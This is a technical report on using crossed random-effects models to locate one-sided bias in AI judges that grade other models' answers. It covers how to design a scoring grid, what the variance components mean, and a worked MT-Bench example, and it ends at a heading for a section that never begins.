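# Crossed random-effects models for locating systematic bias in AI grading

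## How AI grading works, and what a one-sided error is

A crossed random-effects model is a statistical model that splits the variation in a set of scores among several sources at once. Evaluators use it to study AI grading, in which one AI model scores another's answers. Each score depends on the answer's quality, but also on which model graded it, how the grading instructions were worded and what the task was. The statistical model estimates how much each factor affects the score, which helps evaluators find where grading errors lean in one direction.

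Human marking is slow and expensive, so as the number of evaluations rose, researchers started using large language models to mark answers instead, according to *LLM judges on trial*, a post by the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI). The post also warns that these graders seem to have systematic biases, distinct from random noise, such as giving higher marks to longer answers or to models of their own family. The grading model is usually called the judge, and the model whose answers it scores is called the evaluated model.

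### One grading call

UK AISI also maintains Inspect, a software package for running evaluations. *Model Grading*, a page of Inspect's documentation, describes each step of a grading call. The call starts with an item, which consists of a question, such as "What is the capital of France?", and a criterion, in this case that the answer should name Paris. The evaluated model writes its answer. Inspect then fills in a prompt template, a fixed text with slots for the question, the answer, the criterion and the grading instructions, and sends the result to the judge. The judge reasons in writing and ends with a grade, C for correct or I for incorrect. Inspect uses a search pattern to find the last grade in the judge's text and records it as the score. If the search finds no grade, Inspect leaves the item unscored and excludes it from the average.

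If the evaluator names no judge, Inspect uses the evaluated model to grade its own answers. By default, Inspect also runs the judge on its provider's standard settings, which often include some randomness, so a borderline answer can pass on one run and fail on the next.

Other judges give a number. In MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-turn questions, the judge scores each turn from 1 to 10. In *CyclicJudge* (Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues, 2026), five models answered every question ten times, and the same five models scored every answer. That makes 80 × 10 × 5 = 4,000 scores for each evaluated model, or 20,000 in all, and a model's benchmark result is the plain average of its 4,000. An ordinary run uses one answer per question and one judge. Either way, a leaderboard shows only a single average, so readers can't tell how much the judge or the template contributed.

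### Random error and one-sided error

In an invented example, a model's answers deserve an average of 7.0 on a ten-point scale, and the judge scores every item 0.5 too high. Each score also varies at random, with a standard deviation (the typical size of the variation) of 1.5. The random error in the average has a standard error of 1.5/√n, where n is the number of items, so it shrinks as n grows.

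| Items | Standard error | Where the average will usually fall |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.30 | 6.9 to 8.1 |
| 100 | 0.15 | 7.2 to 7.8 |
| 2,500 | 0.03 | 7.44 to 7.56 |

With 25 items, the range includes the true value of 7.0 only because it is so wide. With 2,500 items, the range is narrow and excludes it. Schultzberg (2026), in *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?*, similarly argues that when testing changes to AI products, adding tasks reduces sampling noise but not the bias that arises if the judge treats the old and new versions differently.

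Zhu and colleagues put this into a formula. Suppose an evaluator uses n questions, m answers to each, and K judges picked from a panel of T. The variance of the benchmark average (its expected squared distance from the full panel's average) is then

V(question)/n + V(answer)/(n·m) + V(residual)/(n·m·K) + [V(judge)/K] × (T − K)/(T − 1)

Only the first three terms are divided by the number of questions, so a longer benchmark does not reduce the fourth. With a single judge, the fourth term equals V(judge). On MT-Bench, with one answer per question and one judge, this term made up more than 94% of the total.

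Differences between judges can also be much larger than the variation from rerunning one judge. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, scored the same answers with three judges and reran the grading ten times. Scores for one answer had a standard deviation of about 0.04 to 0.05 across reruns and 0.10 to 0.22 across judges. On faithfulness to a source text, Mistral-Large-3 gave an average score of 0.898 and GPT-4o Mini gave 0.823. Rerunning either judge would not close that gap, and the two averages don't show which judge is closer to the truth.

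A one-sided error may not have the same size, or even the same direction, for every evaluated model. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a pass/fail judge that passes 30% of wrong answers and fails 10% of right ones. If a model is right half the time, the judge's expected pass rate is 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 60%, which is ten points too high. If a model is right 90% of the time, the expected pass rate is 84%, which is six points too low. The two kinds of mistake cancel only when true accuracy is 75%.

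### Why correlation and agreement miss a shift

Evaluators often vet a judge by correlating its scores with human ones. The usual measure, Pearson's correlation, uses only each score's distance from that rater's own mean (*Judge's Verdict*, 2025, gives the formula). Adding 0.5 to every score also adds 0.5 to the mean, so the distances don't change. If people give four answers 5, 6, 8 and 9 and the judge gives 5.5, 6.5, 8.5 and 9.5, the correlation is a perfect 1.

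Real judges come close to this. In *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, Zhu (2026) had Claude Haiku 4.5 check short science answers against ten-element checklists whose correct verdicts were known in advance. Its totals correlated at 0.921 with the correct totals but were too high by 0.46 elements on average, because the judge accepted 10.4% of absent elements and rejected only 0.1% of present ones.

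Two judges' scores can also correlate highly while differing in their averages. In *Can Large Language Models Infer Causal Relationships from Real-World Text?* (2025), the pair of judges with the highest correlation, 0.895, also had the widest gap between their mean scores, 0.122. A pair correlating at 0.820 differed by only 0.004. The paper cites its high correlations as support for its grading method. They support the judges' ranking of the answers, but they are not evidence that the scores are correct on average.

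Repeating the grading is no better as a check, because a judge that makes the same mistake twice agrees with itself. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reliability*, a textbook chapter on measuring AI systems, compares this to a thermometer that always reads two degrees too high. *Reliability without Validity* (2026), a study of 21 judges and about 541,000 judgments, found two judges with repeat reliability above 0.95 and a severe bias toward answers in a particular position. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, is a partial exception because it falls when a judge grades a whole grade higher than the human raters. But it can fall just as far when a judge is too harsh or erratic, and two judges with the same shift can reach a kappa of 1 with each other.

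Signed bias, the average of the judge's score minus the human score, measures one-sided error directly. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) reports it alongside the correlations. On average, LLaMA-3-8B scored 23.0 points above the human raters and Qwen2.5-7B scored 9.5 points above them. LLaMA's average absolute error was 27.7 points, so most of its error came from scoring higher than the human raters.

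Measuring signed bias requires human scores, which are often scarce. Without them, an evaluator with more than one judge can still compare the judges with one another. With one judge under one prompt, nothing in the data varies because of the judge. Zhu found that a standard index of internal consistency was 0.5223 on the Haiku verdicts and 0.5231 on the error-free ones, so the index did not distinguish the lenient judge from a perfect one.

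### Main effects and interactions

Suppose, then, that two judges score the same answers from two evaluated models. These averages are invented:

| | Model X | Model Y | Judge's mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | 8.0 | 7.0 | 7.5 |
| Judge B | 6.5 | 6.5 | 6.5 |
| Model's mean | 7.25 | 6.75 | 7.0 |

The main effect of a judge or a model is its mean score, across everything else, minus the overall mean. Judge A's mean is 7.5 and the overall mean is 7.0, so Judge A's main effect is +0.5. Judge B's is −0.5, Model X's is +0.25 and Model Y's is −0.25.

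If there were only main effects, Judge A would give Model X 7.0 + 0.5 + 0.25 = 7.75, but the score in the table is 8.0. The extra 0.25 is an interaction, a shift that appears only in a particular combination of judge and model. The other three scores differ from their predicted values by the same amount: Judge A with Model Y by −0.25, Judge B with Model X by −0.25, and Judge B with Model Y by +0.25. The four interactions in a two-by-two table always have equal size, so we can't tell from the table whether Judge A is too generous to Model X or Judge B is too harsh on it.

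Judge A's main effect raises both models' scores equally, so it can change whether a model reaches a pass mark of 7.0 but not how the models rank. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Voice-Agent Evaluation* (2026) found a similar pattern, in which human and judge scores often kept the same order but differed in level. The interaction does change the comparison between models. X leads by a full point on Judge A's scores alone, but the models tie on Judge B's.

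The MT-Bench scores collected by Zhu and colleagues contain a larger example. Claude Sonnet 4.6 as judge gave Gemini 3 Flash 8.68 and Qwen 2.5 7B 5.99. Qwen as judge gave both models 8.02, which tied it for first place, although the full panel ranked it last. Favouritism toward itself would explain this, but so might weakness as a judge, since Qwen barely distinguished the five models, scoring them all between 7.87 and 8.02.

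### Random, fixed, crossed and nested

Real grading data have more than two factors, a factor being any feature of the procedure that can vary. With judges, evaluated models and items, each score is a sum:

score = overall mean + judge + model + item + (judge × model) + (judge × item) + (model × item) + remainder

The remainder contains noise and any effect specific to one combination of judge, model and item. The analyst must decide whether each of the other effects is fixed or random. An effect is fixed when its levels are the only ones of interest, so the analyst estimates each level. It is random when its levels represent a larger population, and the main aim is then to estimate that population's spread, called a variance component. In *Random effects structure for confirmatory hypothesis testing*, Barr, Levy and colleagues (2013) suggest asking whether a rerun of the experiment would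 draw different levels. For items the answer is usually yes, because 80 questions represent all the questions someone might have written.

A model can treat judges as a fixed set or as a sample from a larger population. Zhu and colleagues treat their five as fixed. Song, Lee and Jiao (2025), in *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory*, treat two human and seven AI raters as a sample. The fixed approach suits a team that always uses the same judge. Anyone making claims about AI judges in general needs to treat them as a sample, and a handful of judges is a small sample for such claims.

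Two factors are crossed when every level of one meets every level of the other. In the study by Song and colleagues, all nine raters scored all 120 essays, so raters and essays were crossed. A factor is nested when each of its levels occurs inside only one level of another. Questions are nested within domains, for example, because an algebra question belongs only to mathematics. Nesting judges within domains is a problem because if Judge A grades only mathematics and Judge B only law, low law scores could come from a severe judge or from hard questions, and no calculation can separate the two.

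The method has two origins. One is generalizability theory, which Lee Cronbach and colleagues set out at length in 1972 and Robert Brennan consolidated in 2001. It divides measurement error, which classical test theory treats as a single term, among raters, tasks, occasions and other factors, which it calls facets.

The other is psycholinguistics. Building on Coleman's 1964 work, Herbert Clark argued in 1973 that the words in an experiment are a sample just as its participants are, so a result might hold only for the words chosen. Clark's remedy was an approximate significance test. *Mixed-effects modeling with crossed random effects for subjects and items* (Baayen, Davidson and Bates, 2008) showed how to model participants and items together with freely available software. In its teaching example, a response time of 466 milliseconds is the overall average of 522.2, minus 26.2 because the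 participant is fast, 28.3 because the word is easy, and 2.0 for noise (the parts are rounded). In AI grading, judges and evaluated models take the place of participants.

### What a variance cannot show

A large judge variance means that the choice of judge matters, but it doesn't show which judges are lenient. For example, judge effects of +0.5 and −0.5 have a variance of 0.25, and swapping the two effects does not change it. To find the direction of the bias, an evaluator has to look at the estimated effect of each judge, or of each combination.

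Even those effects are relative to the judges and conditions tried. If the answers of both invented models deserve 6.5, Judge B is right and Judge A is too generous, by 1.5 points for X and 0.5 for Y. If they deserve 8.0 and 7.0, Judge A is right and Judge B is too severe by the same amounts. The table is consistent with both possibilities. An error common to every judge goes into the overall mean, so adding a point to all four cells would change none of the judge effects. Finding such an error requires scores from outside the panel. If the prompt template never varies, its effect also goes into the overall mean.

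## Laying out the scoring grid

A scoring grid is a plan of which judges score which answers, under which prompt templates and how many times. To draw one up, an evaluator states the claim the scores must support, lists the factors that could move a score, decides which factors to cross, chooses the number of levels for each factor and the number of repeat calls, and records whatever stays constant. The evaluator does this before scoring begins because no later analysis can separate two factors that always change together.

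A hypothetical team has four candidate judges and five models to evaluate. It wants to know whether any judge favours any model, and whether any such bias depends on the template or the subject. The team has three templates and 60 items, 15 each in mathematics, law, medicine and coding.

### The claim and the factors

The claim may concern a level, such as "Model X averages at least 7.0", or a difference, such as "Model X beats Model Y". A main effect can undermine only a claim about a level. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, gives an example of each: the safety benchmark AILuminate grades models against a threshold, and Chatbot Arena ranks them against one another. The team's claim is about an interaction between judge and evaluated model, so every judge has to score every model.

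The factors to list depend on the claim being tested. In one study, Messing sent 36 safety prompts to four models and had three judges classify the responses. Each pair of prompt and response counted as one item, which made 141 items after three refusals dropped out. That suits a study of how much judges disagree about particular responses. But if a judge favoured one of the four models, the favouritism would be counted in the judge × item term along with every other disagreement, and Messing notes that the framework does not capture interactions between the judge and the evaluated model. The invented team therefore lists evaluated model and item separately. Its items are nested in domains, but its judges, templates and models can all cross with domains.

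### Confounded factors

Two factors are confounded when the grid never varies one without the other. If Judge A always uses Template 1 and averages 7.5, and Judge B always uses Template 2 and averages 6.5, then

1.0 = (Judge A − Judge B) + (Template 1 − Template 2)

Suppose two judges each use a different template, and their average scores differ by 1.0. The judges may differ by 1.0 and the templates by 0, the judges by 0 and the templates by 1.0, or the judges by 3.0 and the templates by −2.0. Ten thousand more scores would only measure the sum more precisely, so statisticians call the two separate differences unidentifiable. If each judge uses both templates, the gap between the judges under one template no longer includes a template difference.

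A grid with a single judge has the same problem. Patel, Rezende and McClain (2026), in *GIM*, a benchmark of 820 problems from Meta, model each score (after a transformation) as

score = a × (ability − difficulty) + leniency + noise

The parameter *a* measures how sharply a problem separates strong models from weak ones. With one judge, raising the leniency by 0.3 and each problem's difficulty by 0.3/*a* would leave the predicted scores unchanged. Patel and colleagues had five judges score the same responses and found that raw leniency differed by up to 8.2 percentage points. Their model sets the five leniencies to sum to zero, so each is relative to the panel's average.

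A model family's favouritism towards its own answers is easy to confuse with the quality of those answers. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) studied judges from four families of open-weight models. A common measure of each family's favouritism correlated at 0.95 with the family's estimated ability, so a high value mostly reflected good answers. Their corrected measure compares different judges on answers from the same family, which is possible only because every family judged every family's answers.

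| Arrangement | What it confounds | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| One template per judge | Judge and template | Every judge uses every template |
| One judge per domain | Severity and domain difficulty | Every judge scores items in every domain |
| One judge throughout | Leniency and item difficulty | A second judge scores the same answers |
| Each model graded only by its own family | Favouritism and answer quality | Other families grade the same answers |
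| One model's answer always shown first | Model and position | Shuffle the order |

### What a single call leaves in the residual

Each cell of the grid is one combination of judge, template, evaluated model and item. With one call per cell, the residual combines the four-way interaction with the judge's random variation between calls. Hardy and Kim (2026) report the same mixing in their own grid in *Knowledge without Wisdom*, where 16 language models rated transcripts of mathematics lessons under several prompts. In the essay study by Song and colleagues, the student × task × rater term also includes the residual.

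A second call to the same cell separates the interaction from random variation between calls. Half the average squared difference between paired calls estimates the random variance. If the residual variance is 0.25 and this estimate is 0.09, the remaining 0.16 is attributed to the interaction. Averaging over repeated calls reduces only the random part.

The residual grows if the analyst also leaves out lower-order interactions. Zhu and colleagues model only main effects, so a judge who is lenient on reasoning tasks and strict on creative ones adds to their residual. The one-sided errors a team is looking for may therefore be in that residual.

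Repeat grading does not account for luck in the answer itself. If a model writes one answer per item and that answer is unusually poor, all 12 of the team's scores for it (four judges, three templates) will tend to be low. This bad luck is then counted in the model × item term, and only a second answer from the model would reveal it. In the MT-Bench data from Zhu and colleagues, the variance between a model's answers to the same question was 0.266 for Qwen 2.5 7B and was estimated at zero for Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6, so extra answers matter more for some models.

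A team rarely needs to repeat every cell. In Messing's safety study, which already had eight repeats, five more would have improved the precision of the average by less than 0.1%. Repeating a few items is enough to estimate the random variation. The repeats should use the same settings the team will use in practice, since a judge set to give its most probable output will give more consistent scores than it does in normal use.

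### Are the judges fixed or random?

Published studies disagree about whether to treat raters as fixed or random. Zhu and colleagues treat judge models as fixed, as does Messing, who argues that they are discrete choices with no meaningful population to sample from. Messing treats template wordings as random, like items, because the benchmark could have worded its instructions differently. Song and colleagues treat raters as random, and so do Hardy and Kim with their 16 models.

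The error bar depends on whether judges are treated as fixed or random. On MT-Bench, the five judges gave Claude's answers an average of 8.61, and the variance between judges was 0.427. If those five judges are the whole panel (fixed), averaging over all of them leaves no error from the choice of judge. If they are a sample (random), another five would give a different average, with a standard error of about √(0.427/4) = 0.33 points. Both calculations are correct, but only the random one supports a claim about other judges like these five.

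*A brief introduction to mixed effects modelling and multi-model inference in ecology* explains that a random-effects model can also predict for judges outside the grid, which fixed estimates cannot do. *Should I use fixed effects or random effects* adds that a group with few observations borrows information from the others, which pulls its estimate toward the overall mean. This helps when some judges have scored much less than others. But the judges must plausibly come from a larger population. The researchers in the essay study picked seven AI raters to cover a range of designs: four OpenAI models, two Gemini models and one Claude model. It is hard to say what population those seven represent.

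Even if the judges can plausibly be treated as a sample from a larger population, a few judges are not enough to estimate how much that population varies. *Fixed or random?*, a simulation study of this problem, reports that the usual minimum for estimating a random-effect variance is five groups in ecology, sometimes eight, but 10 to 20 in psychology and 30 to 50 in sociology. Its authors knew of no systematic analysis behind these numbers. With fewer than five groups, which here are judges, the estimated variance may be zero, and the model would then treat all the judges as equally strict.

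Four judges give only a rough estimate of how much judges vary in the population. If their effects are +0.6, +0.1, −0.2 and −0.5, the estimated variance is 0.66/3 = 0.22, a standard deviation of 0.47 points. The table gives the 95% interval for the population's standard deviation when the estimate is 0.47, assuming the judges are a random draw from a normal distribution and the team knows each judge's effect exactly.

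| Number of judges | Standard deviation in the population |
|---|---|
| 3 | 0.24 to 2.95 |
| 4 | 0.27 to 1.75 |
| 5 | 0.28 to 1.35 |
| 10 | 0.32 to 0.86 |
| 30 | 0.37 to 0.63 |

Adding items would not narrow these intervals, because they already assume perfect measurement of each judge. With three to five judges, it is better to report each judge's effect with its own interval, the gap between the most lenient and the strictest judge (1.1 points here), and how the main result changes when each judge is dropped in turn. Messing ran this last check on the safety data and found that the judge × item interaction made up between 33% and 45% of the variance whichever judge was dropped, so no single judge was responsible for it.

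### How large a pilot

Messing recommends starting with a small crossed pilot and gives minimum sizes for different purposes. A pilot with 30 items, two template wordings and three repeats takes 30 × 2 × 3 = 180 calls for one judge, costs less than a dollar, and is enough to show which source of variance is largest. Usable estimates of the variances need at least three wordings and five repeats, which for the same 30 items means 450 calls for one judge at one temperature (the setting that controls how random a model's output is).

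Confidence intervals come close to their stated coverage only if at least two judges score some of the items. When each item has only one judge, the judge × item variance can't be separated from the item variance, so an answer that its judge scores too low looks the same as one that deserves a low score.

To test the advice, Messing used a subset of a 54,000-call study, in which three judges rated political texts, as a pilot. The pilot had 30 items, three wordings, three judges, three temperatures and five repeats, or 4,050 calls. The sources of variance were ranked correctly from the pilot data. The forecast of the full study's error variance was within 5.8% when judges compared two texts, but 25.5% too low when they rated texts from 1 to 5. An independent pilot might do worse, because these pilot data were part of the full data.

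The advice on template wordings deserves some caution. In Messing's simulations, the estimated variance between wordings was off by 4% to 5% on average with two wordings and by less than 4% with three or more. But these are averages over a thousand simulated pilots, and any one pilot with three wordings can be off by far more, for the same reason that one with three judges can. Messing also found that nominal 95% intervals may cover the true value only 80% to 90% of the time when a factor has about three levels. To get better intervals, Messing recommends a parametric bootstrap, which simulates new data from the fitted model.

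These sizes are for measuring an overall average precisely. Detecting favouritism requires each judge to score enough answers from each evaluated model, and 30 items split among several models would leave only a handful per model.

### Choosing the templates

The easiest way to get several templates is to ask a language model to paraphrase one. Messing did this, keeping the original as one of five versions, and describes the resulting estimates of prompt sensitivity as a lower bound. Paraphrases from one model may be more alike than instructions written by different researchers. Formatting can matter much more than rewording. Messing cites work by Sclar and colleagues in which formatting choices alone changed accuracy by up to 76 percentage points. A small template effect across machine paraphrases is therefore weak evidence that wording doesn't matter.

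A better set includes templates that different people wrote independently from the same rubric. Treating wording as a random effect assumes that the versions are interchangeable, which for Messing means that they share the task, output format and style of reasoning. If one template uses a scale of 1 to 5 and another uses 1 to 10, the team should model the scale as a separate fixed factor, and do the same for any other deliberate change.

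In one experiment, *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges* (2026) crossed 40 items with 48 prompts, both orders of the answers and four repeats at each of two temperatures, for 66,560 calls across two judges. A later experiment tested a prediction about which way changing a single clause of the prompt would move the judges' preference for a position. The result met the study's criterion for Qwen3.6-27B but not for Gemma4-31B-IT, a difference that a grid with one judge could not have shown.

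With only three templates, the invented team should treat them as fixed and report the effect of each one.

### Order and authorship

Scores also depend on what the judge has just read. In *Trustworthy Method Comparison with AI Judges*, Li and Ding (2026) had three judges accept or reject 30 research proposals in 200 shuffled batches, each with all 30 proposals in one context. Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted 73.0% of the proposals that came right after a rejection and 66.6% of those that came right after an acceptance. If Model X's answers always followed those of a strong Model Y, X would lose some passes because of the order.

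Grading each answer in a fresh call removes this dependence. If cost forces a team to use batches, it should shuffle the answers anew for each batch and record every answer's batch and position. Li and Ding also tried a Williams design, a balanced set of orders in which each item appears equally often in every position and directly after every other item. In simulations with six items, it raised the chance of picking the best one by 1.2 to 3.1 percentage points for a judge that treated the first position differently, and made no detectable difference for another judge. A plain shuffle is therefore almost as good. Judges that compare two answers side by side also have order effects, so a team should show them each pair in both orders.

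The evaluator should also hide who wrote each answer by deleting model names, including any in the answer itself, and giving the answers neutral labels that change from item to item. A judge may still recognize its own style, so it may still favor its own answers. To test whether the name itself affects scores, the evaluator can make name visibility a factor in the design and show the judge the same answers with and without names.

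### Grids with missing cells

Few real grids are complete. Patel and colleagues had 53 configurations of models and a small human comparison group, 820 problems and five judges, which makes 217,300 possible cells, and they obtained scores for 203,800. Calls fail more often on hard problems when a model has a large reasoning budget, so counting a failed call as zero lowers the model's score for a fault in the infrastructure. GPT-5.4 failed on 2.3% of attempts at its highest reasoning setting, and counting those failures as zero put its plain average below that of the next setting down. Once Patel and colleagues treated the failures as missing and adjusted for problem difficulty, the highest setting scored better than the one below it. However, if a model times out because it can't solve the problem, dropping the failure inflates its score, so the evaluator should record why each cell is empty.

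A team can also leave cells empty to save money, but the grid must stay connected, meaning that a chain of shared answers links every judge to every other. If Judges A and B score only Models V and W, while C and D score only X, Y and Z, the grid splits in two, and the team can't tell whether scores are lower in one half because its judges are strict or because its models are weak. Having Judge B score Model X as well would join the halves, but every comparison between them would then depend on that one set of scores. Even in a connected grid, the team can estimate the interaction between a judge and a model only if that judge has scored that model, so it can't tell whether Judge A favours Model Z if A never scores Z.

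Zhu and colleagues propose assigning one judge to each answer and rotating through the judges. If every judge appears equally often, their average offsets cancel, and the rotation needs no more calls than a single judge would. On MT-Bench, with five calls per question, the top-ranked model differed from the full panel's choice in 51% of 5,000 resamples with a single judge and in 20% with the rotation.

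The questions need to be shuffled before judges take turns scoring the answers. Otherwise, if the questions cycle through five subjects and there are five judges, each judge gets only one subject. Even with shuffling, no two judges score the same answer, so rotation doesn't directly show where they disagree. It requires fewer scores than a crossed grid, which makes it useful for scoring models once a crossed grid has shown how the judges score.

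### Keeping records and counting the calls

The team's findings apply only under the conditions it held constant, so it has to record them. Messing's minimum list covers the exact text of every template, the judge's name, version and provider, the date, the temperature, the number of repeats and the rule for extracting the score. A fuller list adds the serving software, the batch size and any reduction in numerical precision. The version matters because the same name can refer to different models over time, as has happened with the judge name in the original MT-Bench code, which gives no version.

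The invented team's five models each answer 60 items once, which makes 300 answers. Four judges score every answer under three templates, so the full grid takes 4 × 3 × 5 × 60 = 3,600 grading calls.

| Effect | Combinations | Scores per combination |
|---|---|---|
| Judge | 4 | 900 |
| Template | 3 | 1,200 |
| Judge × model | 20 | 180 |
| Judge × domain | 16 | 225 |
| Judge × model × domain | 80 | 45 |
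| Judge × template × model × item | 3,600 | 1 |

The 180 scores for each pairing of judge and model come from 60 answers, each scored under three templates, so they carry less information than scores for 180 separate answers would. Within a single domain, each pairing has only 15 answers, so only a large bias would show up.

Scoring every cell twice would double the total to 7,200 calls. Repeating only 12 items, three from each domain, adds 720 calls for a total of 4,320 and still gives 720 pairs of scores for estimating the random variation.

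To save money, the team could instead give each item to only two of the four judges. Each of the six possible pairs of judges would take ten items, two or three from each domain, and score all five models' answers to them. This would halve the grid to 1,800 calls and keep it connected, but leave only 30 answers for each combination of judge and model. Since the team is looking for favouritism, the full grid with 12 repeated items is a better use of the budget.

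## Fitting the model and reading its variance components

At the end of the grading run, the evaluator has a table with one row per call and columns for the score, judge, template, evaluated model, domain and item. The next step is to fit one equation to the whole table. In the invented team's equation, each score is the sum of an overall mean, 13 effects and a residual:

score = overall mean + judge + template + model + domain + item within domain + (judge × template) + (judge × model) + (judge × domain) + (template × model) + (template × domain) + (model × domain) + (judge × item) + (model × item) + residual

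"Model" here means the evaluated model. The last column of the table gives the number of levels of each effect in the team's grid.

| Effect | What it captures | Levels |
|---|---|---|
| Judge | How far one judge scores above or below the others on everything | 4 |
| Template | A shift that one wording causes for every judge and model | 3 |
| Model | One model's average quality, as the panel scores it | 5 |
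| Domain | Higher or lower scores in one subject | 4 |
| Item within domain | An easy or hard question, compared with others in its subject | 60 |
| Judge × template | One judge's particular reaction to one wording | 12 |
| Judge × model | Extra credit or harshness from one judge toward one model | 20 |
| Judge × domain | One judge's extra strictness or leniency in one subject | 16 |
| Template × model | A wording that helps or hurts one model | 15 |
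| Template × domain | A wording that raises or lowers scores in one subject | 12 |
| Model × domain | One model's strength or weakness in one subject | 20 |
| Judge × item | One judge's unusual reading of one question | 240 |
| Model × item | The quality of one particular answer, including luck | 300 |
| Residual | Everything else in a single call | 3,600 |

Only some of these effects are grading errors. The model × domain effect mostly reflects real differences in skill, since a model can be better at coding than at law. Errors that differ between judges or template wordings show up in the effects that involve the judge or the template. A judge's bias toward particular models would show up in the judge × model effect.

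Leaving out the model × item effect would make the error bars too narrow, because the fit would treat the 12 scores of one lucky answer as 12 separate pieces of evidence that the model is good.

The residual includes any variance that the model has no term for. In *The Coin Flip Judge* (2026), two judges scored answers to 29 questions 50 times. The paper attributes 44.7% of the variance in scores to randomness in the judges' output, but the reliability of each judge's repeated scores (0.58 and 0.77) implies only 42% and 23%. The pooled figure is probably higher because it also includes stable differences between the two judges, or between the two answers to each question.

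### The lme4 formula

The usual free software for fitting this equation is lme4, a package for the statistical language R, which Bates, Mächler and colleagues (2014) describe in *Fitting linear mixed-effects models using lme4*. If every effect is random, the formula is:

```
score ~ 1 + (1 | judge) + (1 | template) + (1 | evaluated) +
  (1 | domain) + (1 | item) +
  (1 | judge:template) + (1 | judge:evaluated) + (1 | judge:domain) +
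  (1 | template:evaluated) + (1 | template:domain) +
  (1 | evaluated:domain) + (1 | judge:item) + (1 | evaluated:item)
```

The `1` after the tilde is the overall mean. A term such as `(1 | judge)` gives each judge its own shift. lme4 assumes these shifts come from a normal distribution centred on zero and estimates its variance. A colon combines factors, so `judge:evaluated` has 20 levels. lme4 includes the residual automatically, so the formula has no term for it.

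The formula works only if every item has a unique label. If the numbering restarts at 1 in each domain, `(1 | item)` treats the first mathematics question and the first law question as the same item. Bates and colleagues give a shorthand for nested factors, `(1 | domain/item)`, but unique labels are simpler because they also keep the judge × item and model × item terms correct.

The team should treat the three templates and four domains as fixed effects by writing `template + domain` in place of their two random terms. Interactions between a fixed and a random factor stay random, as in Messing's equation, where the judge effects are fixed but their interactions with items and wordings are random.

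The team also needs two three-way terms, `(1 | judge:evaluated:domain)` and `(1 | judge:template:evaluated)`, to learn whether favouritism depends on the subject or the template. Without them, extra credit that one judge gives one model only in law would be split between the two-way effects and the residual.

The team scored 12 items twice, so it can also add `(1 | judge:template:evaluated:item)`, which separates the four-way interaction from random variation between calls. This term has 3,600 levels for 4,320 scores. Without the repeats, there would be one score per level, and lme4 would stop with an error. lme4 would also give an error for `(1 | judge)` if there were only one judge, and deleting that term would merge the judge's errors into the other components, as Zhu points out.

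### A worked example

Zhu and colleagues publish a small table that makes the arithmetic easier to see. It lists the average MT-Bench score that each of their five judges gave each of the same five models. The calculations from it in this section are original to this report.

| Evaluated model | Qwen as judge | Llama as judge | GPT as judge | Gemini as judge | Claude as judge | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
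| Gemini 3 Flash | 8.02 | 8.98 | 8.20 | 9.88 | 8.68 | 8.75 |
| GPT-5.2 | 7.91 | 8.81 | 8.67 | 9.71 | 8.49 | 8.72 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 7.96 | 9.06 | 7.91 | 9.62 | 8.52 | 8.61 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.87 | 8.71 | 6.90 | 8.58 | 7.26 | 7.86 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 8.02 | 8.39 | 6.09 | 7.16 | 5.99 | 7.13 |
| Mean | 7.96 | 8.79 | 7.55 | 8.99 | 7.79 | 8.22 |

Subtracting the overall mean of 8.22 from each column mean gives the judge effects: Qwen −0.26, Llama +0.57, GPT −0.66, Gemini +0.77 and Claude −0.43. Subtracting it from each row mean gives the model effects: Gemini +0.54, GPT +0.50, Claude +0.40, Llama −0.35 and Qwen −1.09.

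The interaction is the difference between a cell's actual average and the average the main effects predict. For Claude's scores of Qwen's answers, the main effects predict 8.22 − 0.43 − 1.09 = 6.70. The actual average is 5.99, so the interaction is −0.71.

| Evaluated model | Qwen as judge | Llama as judge | GPT as judge | Gemini as judge | Claude as judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | −0.47 | −0.35 | +0.11 | +0.35 | +0.36 |
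| GPT | −0.55 | −0.48 | +0.61 | +0.22 | +0.20 |
| Claude | −0.39 | −0.13 | −0.04 | +0.23 | +0.33 |
| Llama | +0.27 | +0.27 | −0.30 | −0.06 | −0.18 |
| Qwen | +1.15 | +0.69 | −0.38 | −0.74 | −0.71 |

The next step is to turn these effects into variances. The 25 interactions have a sum of squares of 5.21. They must add up to zero in every row and column, so only 4 × 4 = 16 are free to vary, and the interaction mean square is 5.21/16 = 0.326. The five judge effects have a sum of squares of 1.618, and four of them are free to vary. Each is an average over five models, so the judge mean square is 5 × 1.618/4 = 2.022. The same calculation for the evaluated models gives a mean square of 5 × 2.001/4 = 2.501.

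The judge mean square is too large to use as it stands. Even if all five judges were equally strict, their averages would differ somewhat, because each judge's five interactions don't cancel exactly. Expected mean squares, which Stanford AIMS Lab derives for a table like this one, show how much to subtract:

- expected interaction mean square = V(judge × model)
- expected judge mean square = V(judge × model) + 5 × V(judge)
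- expected model mean square = V(judge × model) + 5 × V(model)

Solving for the variances gives V(judge × model) = 0.326, V(judge) = (2.022 − 0.326)/5 = 0.339 and V(model) = (2.501 − 0.326)/5 = 0.435. The judges' severity and their reactions to particular models therefore each vary almost as much as the quality of the models.

Each cell is an average over a limited number of questions, so 0.326 includes some sampling noise. The margins of error Zhu and colleagues report for these averages imply a noise variance below 0.01 per cell, which is too small to matter here.

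The 0.326 can't all be read as favouritism, because judges also differ in how widely they spread their scores. Qwen's averages as a judge span only 0.15 points from the lowest-scoring model to the highest, while Gemini's span 2.72. A judge with a narrow range scores weak models higher than the main effects predict and strong models lower, which matches the signs in the Qwen and Llama columns. Giving each of the five judges its own factor for stretching or compressing the differences between models accounts for 93% of the interaction sum of squares. This table can't fully separate the two explanations, because leniency toward the weakest model also narrows a judge's range.

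### Restricted maximum likelihood

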